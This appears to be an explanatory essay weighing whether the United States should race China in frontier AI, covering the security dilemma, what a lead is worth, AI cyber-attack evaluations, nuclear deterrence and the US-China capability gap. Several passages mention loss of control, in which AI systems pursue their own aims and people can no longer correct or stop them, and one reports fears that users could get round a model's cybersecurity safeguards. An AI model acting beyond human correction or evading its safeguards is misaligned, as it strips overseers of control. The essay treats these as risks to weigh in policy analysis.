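# Should the United States prioritise competition in frontier AI over counting on rivals' restraint?

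## The argument for competing and the positions around it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of building its successors. American policymakers disagree about how fast their country should develop it. One camp argues that rivals, above all China, will not slow down, so the United States should put staying ahead before restraint. The opposing camp fears a race in which each side develops AI as fast as it can to avoid falling behind. It expects such a race to produce systems that nobody can control.

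On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to ask companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, NPR reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On the 13th, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He said "we can put guardrails" but named none, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for warning of things that he said would not happen. By the 14th he was calling the alarm "a hoax", according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

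Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, gave a little more of the reasoning. He opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", NPR reported, and warned that a hurried attempt by Congress to regulate would lose the race. Neither man explained why China could not slow down too, a claim that needs its own argument.

### Who builds frontier AI

Developers train a frontier model by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. Training requires compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity, and it costs so much that only a handful of companies can afford it. The leading American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The leading Chinese companies include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

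American officials began to take the Chinese companies more seriously in January 2025, when DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1. Trump called it a "wake-up call". The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib wrote in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that many Americans concluded that China had caught up and that the United States therefore had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, and they thought a close contest was a reason to call the race off.

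The United States can try to hold a rival back by limiting its access to computing power, without developing AI any faster itself. American companies design the most capable chips, and the government restricts their sale to China.

### Six premises

The full argument for competing runs as follows.

1. A lead in frontier AI is worth a great deal, in wealth, military strength or both. (A lead here is the time, in months, that the follower needs to reach the leader's present level if the leader keeps moving as before.)
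2. China can compete for that lead, and will.
3. If the United States slowed down alone, it would hand the lead to China.
4. The United States cannot rely on an agreement under which both countries slow down.
5. An American lead is better for the world than a Chinese one.
6. The dangers of racing are smaller than the danger of losing.

These premises are meant to show that the United States should put staying ahead before restraint. They are not equally important, and the conclusion can still hold if some of them are false.

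The argument for competing depends on a lead being valuable, but people mean different things by winning. The White House says in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Others mean building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. They expect it to bring a decisive advantage, enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Elliot Leavy, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), counts both as winning and thinks a slowdown would forfeit both. He adds that China already leads in models that anyone may download and modify, with three billion downloads of Qwen in six months.

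How much risk a country should take to win depends on what it would lose by coming second. If it would lose money and influence over markets and standards, it could try again, so that loss is a poor reason to risk catastrophe. Preventing a hostile power from gaining a decisive advantage would justify much larger risks, but AI powerful enough to confer that advantage would also do the most harm if its makers lost control of it. Advocates who argue that losing would be this dangerous therefore also imply that racing would be more dangerous.

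The argument for competing can rest on a weaker premise about China than its advocates usually use. A fair chance that Beijing is racing would be enough to justify some insurance. But if China could not catch up, the United States could take its time and still be ahead, so the argument would support having a lead but not hurrying.

The claim about slowing alone is a matter of degree. A country that is a year ahead can spend some months of that year on safety and remain in front, provided the follower does not speed up. The claim also does not apply to a slowdown that both countries make together. Ruling out a joint slowdown requires the claim about agreements, which short versions of the argument leave out. Without that claim, the other premises are compatible with negotiating first.

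An American president who argues purely from national interest doesn't need to claim that an American lead is better for the world, because he would want the lead anyway. But that claim is necessary for anyone who asks Europeans or Indians to support the American effort, and for an AI researcher who cares mainly about how things turn out for humanity.

Racing lowers the odds of losing but does not remove them, which people often overlook when they compare the dangers. It also raises the odds of other dangers, such as loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of China ending up ahead from 40 to 30 per cent and raises the chance of loss of control from 5 to 10 per cent. Because the first chance falls by twice as many points as the second rises, anyone who thinks loss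 of control is more than twice as bad as a Chinese lead should reject racing on these terms, however much they dread a Chinese lead.

Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, argued from the same comparison in September 2026. He granted that AI was not "100 per cent good" but said that being left behind was "probably the biggest danger now" (IANS, *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries*, 2026). He was talking mostly about countries that fail to adopt AI. A country can adopt AI quickly without building the next frontier model quickly, so his remark supports racing less than it seems to.

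### The security dilemma

The argument assumes that China will act the same way whatever the United States does. In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why this can be a mistake. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and all end up with more weapons and less security, even if each only wanted to be left alone.

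Jervis thought the severity of this dilemma depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state's neighbours can tell its defensive preparations from its offensive ones. Where defence has the advantage and looks different from offence, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. The dilemma is worst where attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike.

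Frontier AI seems close to the worst case of the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and an outsider who sees only a large data centre cannot tell which use its owner intends. If leaders on both sides also believe that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, each has reason to fear falling even a few months behind. Some of China's effort may then be a response to America's. If so, a policy that Washington justifies by citing Chinese racing will produce more of that racing.

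In the September exchange, for example, each side described the same proposed slowdown as serving the other. Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

Advocates of competition can reply that Jervis's dilemma describes states that mainly want safety. If the Chinese leadership wants dominance for its own sake, American restraint will not calm it and may tempt it. The dilemma therefore makes the premise that China will compete depend on what the leadership wants and how it interprets American actions, but does not refute the premise.

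### Three policies that debaters run together

The phrase "slowing down" covers two quite different policies, and arguments for competing tend to attack one while dismissing both.

One policy is for the United States to slow down and trust its rivals to hold back, without asking for any commitment it can check. Almost nobody defends this. Amodei wanted democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, asked for "mutual slowing" by the United States and China. Otherwise, he warned, "we risk running the same race with China".

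The closest thing to an endorsement of one-sided restraint came from Trump's own circle. NPR reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He may well have been calling their bluff. But if the leading American companies had slowed down, and no other American company had taken their place, they would have done what Trump said would help China.

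A different policy is to seek mutual, verified restraint, in which each country slows development on condition that the other does and checks that the other is complying. Evidence that China would break a handshake deal is a good reason to reject such deals, but this policy already assumes distrust, which is why negotiators ask for inspections. Opponents of the policy have to show that verification would fail, that a party could stage a breakout (a secret or sudden resumption of development) before the other noticed, or that the drawbacks of negotiating would outweigh the benefits.

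Advocates of developing at full speed often argue that America must race because China cannot be trusted. This argument is incomplete because it doesn't rule out all the alternatives among the three policies. Goldstein and Salib imagine a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. If the two runners can only win or lose, each should run "like mad", but if they can agree to cancel the race, they should. Goldstein and Salib still need to explain how each runner would know that the other had really stopped, and they propose a joint laboratory and mutual transparency about the most capable models. Their example shows only that an agreement to stop has to be examined before anyone rules it out.

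The United States can compete without developing AI at full speed. It can defend a lead by denying rivals chips, guarding its companies' secrets against theft, or building more data centres, and still require developers to pause for tests. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team for acceleration argued that the United States must not slow progress until proper legislation is ready, and also wanted export controls. The opposing team answered that speed and innovation do not produce national security by themselves. This disagreement is about how to compete, and it would persist even if everyone agreed that China was untrustworthy.

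### Who holds which position

The Trump administration comes closest to supporting full speed. In its 2025 plan, the White House described a "race to achieve global dominance", compared it to the space race, and proposed to cut regulation, speed up the building of data centres, export American AI to allies and tighten controls on chips. It also recommended research into interpreting and controlling AI systems, and government evaluation of the national security risks of frontier models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models, but Garekar reports that the White House barred two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks that same month because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. The administration therefore accepts that some dangers justify a delay, but it has not accepted that the general pace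 of development is one of them.

In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) wrote that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates", adding, "They will proceed." Many people now borrow the line. He was writing about technologies with military and national security uses, and he acknowledged that Palantir, which sells software to American defence and intelligence agencies, had a stake in the matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, recounts that the company repeated the line in a 22-point post in April 2026, again about AI weapons. A prediction about weapons programmes does not necessarily apply to every general-purpose model, although weapons programmes and general-purpose models overlap more as the models improve.

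Karp is also concerned about the danger. *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (gentic.news, 2026) reports second-hand that he would strongly favour pausing AI completely if America had no adversaries. If that is his view, his case for racing depends almost entirely on what adversaries would do, and a pause that demonstrably bound them would answer his objection.

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an early full statement of the argument. A former researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, he published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* holds that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still in the contest, and that the free world's survival is at stake. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism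 Forum, he feared that a Chinese victory could make a totalitarian world order permanent. The heading of one section, which Aalborg University lists as required reading for a course, calls a "healthy lead" decisive for safety, because a country needs to be well ahead to have time to be careful. On this view, the lead can be used to make AI safer, so people who worry about loss of control also have a reason to want one. Lawfare noted that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the thesis.

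Anthropic wants the United States to secure its lead in AI before holding talks with China. In May 2026, its paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (reproduced in the blog post *Science Fiction Double Feature*, 2026) called it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The company asked for tighter chip controls and expected safety talks with China to be most likely to succeed from a position of strength. Amodei's September essay put more emphasis on slowing down, but he presented this as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead.

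The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reverses Anthropic's order and would have the United States pause and negotiate first, then compete if the negotiations fail. Both organisations can accept that China is a dangerous rival. They disagree about whether bargaining works better before or after the American lead grows, and about how much danger the delay would add.

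Advocates of a moratorium go further by seeking a halt to frontier development, in some versions with no end date. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI told a Future of Life Institute podcast that developers "don't know what we're doing" and need time to learn how to control the technology, if anyone can. Most of these advocates do not ask the United States to stop alone and hope that rivals follow. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* calls for a pause through "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations". In a flyer, PauseAI concedes that China might never agree but says "We should still try."

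## What a lead in frontier AI would be worth

Aschenbrenner, an advocate of racing, argued that the leader in frontier AI would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but reconstructs the reasoning behind this claim. On this reasoning, AI systems would take over most labour, including research, and the country that controlled them would pull ahead in technology and wealth, then convert both into military superiority.

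Each of those steps takes time, during which the follower also advances. Very advanced AI might well overwhelm a country with only today's models, but the leader's rival may be just one step behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that if AI improves through many small steps, a decisive advantage might require a lead of fifteen steps. A lead of months therefore has to grow or last before it can give one state power over all the others.

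### AI that speeds up AI research

A small lead could grow if AI took over the work of improving AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the first group to automate AI research could get better models, which would do better research and produce still better models. With a large enough lead, that group could interfere with its rivals' AI programmes and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

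The leader can gain from faster progress even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. If the follower is L months behind and the doubling time is D months, the leader's AI can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower's. With a six-month lead, that is 1.7 times as long at the older rate and 2.4 times at the newer one. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, a hypothetical figure, the same lead would let the leader's AI handle tasks 64 times as long.

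This would produce a decisive advantage only if research kept accelerating for long enough and the follower did not soon start the same process with copied methods. Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt the first condition in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that returns on extra effort normally diminish and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would hold the leader back however clever its models became.

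Anthropic's *2028* (2026) answers that the shortage of chips would hurt China more. Developers need compute to run the experiments that yield better algorithms, and they will need still more once models do the research, so "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and measures against copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But nobody knows how quickly the returns to automated research would diminish, and this uncertainty causes most of the disagreement about what a lead is worth.

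### Cyber operations and the Mythos head start

Claude Mythos Preview is a recent case of a country having a powerful capability first. Anthropic announced the model, which is unusually skilled at breaking into computer systems, on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. One of these, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three runs out of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

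An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because the organisations that reported a surge of discoveries had also begun to spend far more on looking. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

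Anthropic used the head start for defence by letting about 50 partners search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Repairs elsewhere fell far behind. The volunteers and others who maintain open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that much of the customary 90-day period for fixing flaws remained. Schneier found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

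How long the head start lasted depends on which rival and which skill are considered. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two runs out of ten. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had shrunk within a month, though both models were American. Epoch AI later judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

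Chinese developers caught up first at finding flaws. On 13 June Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, which performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted searches, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Chinese developers made slower progress at carrying out a whole attack. In July the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack once in ten tries and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test of 41 known flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

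On 8 December AISI reported that a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched Mythos 5, the modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. On one simulated network, Kimi completed the attack in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The report came eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and six months after it released Mythos 5. China Books Review's *Before parity* had reported in the spring that Anthropic's founder expected Chinese developers to need six to twelve months to catch up. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lead over criminals ended at the same time as the lead over China. By then, two newer OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 had managed to do. None of these networks had live defenders, so the results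 are weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded target.

The head start was long enough to find thousands of flaws and begin repairing them. There is no public sign that it let the United States force anything on China. In September China's intelligence chief named Mythos as a threat to his country's infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used it against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). This episode is weak evidence about what an aggressive government could do, because such a government would hide the model and leave the flaws unpatched. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

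Even then, to gain a decisive advantage, the attacker would have to stay hidden after breaking in, disable a great many systems at once, and follow up with force before the victim could restore them.

### Weapons and nuclear deterrents

A state that wants to impose its will on China, Russia or the United States has to deal with their nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would make this possible. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about a fiftieth of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it.

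To undo this, AI would have to let its owner either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and nobody can rehearse its thousands of steps under real conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

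The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon lists decoys, command systems with no connection to outside networks, and random choices that no intelligence can predict. A country facing an excellent missile shield could smuggle small bombs across the border or send them by underwater drone. He expects states to adopt countermeasures as the danger of a first strike grows, though how quickly and how well they act would depend on their politics and military organisations.

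In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a writer, argue that few leaders would gamble on a first strike even if it were 95 per cent effective, because the surviving 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. They also note that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to conquer the world.

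*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it costs too much. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the country under attack can afford more missiles than the attacker can stop. He expects AI to take over most of the design and engineering that make military hardware expensive. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites to track submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

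Pimpale's forecast doesn't quite support his conclusion. He forecasts that AI could cut costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the $10 million interceptor level with the $1 million missile. In his example of a leader that comes out ahead, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold cut. The prices are only illustrations, but they show how far AI would have to cut costs for the argument to work. The rival would also have to go without comparable AI for as long as the leader needed to build and launch all this equipment. In a longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale grants that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but he expects the leader to develop countermeasures faster.

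*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* questions whether the defender would have that time. It argues that rivals have always been able to secure their arsenals because military technology advanced slowly, but that automated research could put one country years or decades ahead before the other had adapted. Fearon's argument therefore looks strong if the lead is a matter of months and AI progress stays near today's pace. It would be weaker if AI research accelerated sharply and factories could keep up with the new designs.

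A lead could still matter a great deal in a smaller war. Fearon accepts that a country with much better cyber tools might disable an enemy's communications and gain a large advantage in conventional fighting, at least for a while. Better targeting might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, or help the United States repel one. Such advantages are a serious reason to want a lead, though they fall well short of power over all other states.

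### Economic growth and putting AI to use

AI could also change the balance of power by making one country much richer, but ordinary differences in growth take years to do this. If AI raised the leader's growth from 3 to 10 per cent a year while its rival's stayed at 3, the size of the leader's economy relative to its rival's would rise by about 7 per cent in the first year and take more than ten years to double. A lead of months would be decisive only if growth were far faster than that and the rival could not buy or copy the technology behind it. Fearon adds that even a huge economy does not enable a country to conquer a nuclear power.

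Growth also depends on how widely people use AI. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five contests between the United States and China, only one of which is to build the best model. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has a system for turning commercial technology into military equipment. American security agencies buy slowly and don't get early access to the latest models.

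Amodei has argued that a lead in AI could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a better model does not produce drones by itself, because people still have to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. But it also says that a government could field some new capabilities, such as coordinating drone swarms, within weeks. That seems plausible for software that runs on drones an army already has.

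### A race without a finish line

All of these routes take time, and the leader may not keep its lead long enough. Arbel and Tokson describe how quickly knowledge about AI spreads. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later.

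Competitors can also train their models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A state could also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest withstands a determined effort by a major power. AI companies are generally at level two or three.

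Diffusion is not inevitable in every industry. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, because those industries depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Anthropic's confidence in compute is based on the same kind of advantage.

Arbel and Tokson conclude in Lawfare that "race" is the wrong word because there is no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when the Americans got there first, but a country with the best AI model has to build a better one a few months later. A lasting victory, they argue, would require permanently disabling the competitor through conquest, destruction or a threat terrible enough to force submission. They still think an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other global industry.

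Their case is weakest on superintelligence. They accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, and argue mainly that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. That is a good reason not to hurry, but it doesn't show that the advantages would be small.

Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line but still wants to compete. It describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" over who shapes the rules for AI, in which countries compete on the quality of their models, adoption at home, spread abroad and political stability. The Mythos case fits this description fairly well. No single model gave the United States a lasting advantage, but a country that keeps releasing the best model gets a series of short head starts, which it can use to repair its own systems or attack someone else's.

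### What the prize implies for policy

The case for racing almost regardless of expense or risk depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. That would require AI research to accelerate a great deal and the leader to keep its methods from its rivals. If the contest is a lasting one in which nobody can gain such an advantage, it makes sense to spend money on chips, security and rapid adoption, but not to accept a substantial risk of catastrophe for a few months' lead.

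China can make the same calculation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state that seeks sole dominance through AI. According to China Books Review, China's incentive for sabotage grows the further behind it believes itself to be, and Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that its time to act was running out. The advantage need not be real to have this effect, since governments act on what they expect AI to do, as Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Any rival who believes President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" has as strong a reason to stop the Americans as they have to race.

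## Whether China is racing and how close it is

People who say that China is racing usually claim both that its AI is close to America's and that its government is trying to get ahead. Anyone with access to Chinese and American models can test the first claim by comparing them, but outsiders can only infer the government's aims from its spending, purchases and public statements.

### The gap in months

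In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where statisticians estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, so it succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

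The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 points on CAISI's scale, and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that were not public. The choice of tests greatly affects the apparent gap. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 on one mathematics contest, but they scored 46 and 79 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles, and 44 and 78 on rewriting programs in another language.

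Percentages make the gap between US and Chinese models look small, because the difference in scores shrinks as the best models approach full marks, even if the follower still takes just as long to reach each new level. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

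Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 caused the biggest disagreement. In July, in tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites and apps. Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the model was at least four months behind, probably six, and that it did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use. In CAISI's cyber tests that month, it also fell well short of the best American models.

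Other estimates fall in a similar range. Britain's AI Security Institute had put open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In November the gap seemed likely to widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Moonshot took six months to match Mythos 5 at hacking, which is also within these ranges.

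Estimates generally put Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind American ones in general ability, with shorter gaps in some skills. But these estimates mostly compare released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models could be larger. That gap may also become harder to measure because Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic noted in May.

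### Chips

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei could fall from 4 to 2 per cent even while raising its output by half, if Nvidia tripled its own.

These figures cover what one Chinese company can make, not everything Chinese developers can use. They leave out other Chinese chipmakers and, on the American side, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. They also leave out the American chips that Chinese developers obtain. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship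 models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This got round the export controls, which covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

Anthropic also cites a study which estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and campaigns for tighter controls, so its choice of figures should be treated with caution. But some Chinese executives agree that chips are important. One, at a large cloud company, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

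New American rules are a test of how much this foreign compute matters. In November Washington restricted access to overseas data centres, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, delayed its GLM-5.5 model, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

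### Distillation

Chinese developers also stay close through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to imitate the answers. These answers contain worked solutions that the developer would otherwise have to get from paid experts or expensive experiments. Anthropic reports that a former ByteDance researcher said Chinese companies used this shortcut to avoid investing in their own data, and that a Chinese state-owned outlet called distillation the industry's "back door".

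Distillation makes restrictions on chips less effective, because a developer needs less compute to copy a skill from a stronger model than to discover how to teach it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that Chinese companies were using distillation more widely. But the method still takes a fair amount of compute. A developer can also only copy what the stronger model can already do, so a company that relied entirely on distillation would stay close behind the leader without overtaking it.

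It is therefore important to know how much of China's progress would survive without American help, which the gap in months does not show. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. If the second part is large, China is close to the frontier partly because it draws on American technology and expertise, and its current position is weak evidence of how fast it would progress alone.

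Copying explains only part of China's progress in AI. Anthropic, which has complained about distillation more than most, says Chinese companies have world-class talent and notes that China has cheap, abundant energy. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think Chinese developers have also learned to use their chips more efficiently because they have fewer of them.

### What Beijing wants

Spending heavily on AI does not make a country a racer unless it is also hurrying for fear of falling behind.

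China's spending and military plans are evidence that it wants to lead in AI. Anthropic says the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Two of the main programmes, Made in China 2025 and the national chip investment fund, began years before the American export controls, so China's ambitions cannot simply be a reaction to them. Chinese military strategists hope AI will help their forces catch up with America's and then surpass them. The military is already buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

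Some Chinese companies also state ambitious goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025 and has said the company's primary objective is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the tasks people do.

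All this shows that China wants to be a leading AI power, but it is weaker evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. A government that only wanted to stop depending on American suppliers would also pay for chip factories, and an army can put AI in drones without expecting AI to become superhuman. Wu's company sells cloud computing, so he, like American executives, gains when people expect huge demand.

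The Chinese government seems to prioritise putting AI to use. Under its AI+ Initiative, Beijing is promoting AI across the economy and the state, and it gives high priority to "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They say China does not publicly talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite an April 2025 debate on the question in the newsletter ChinaTalk. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so its public position may be changing.

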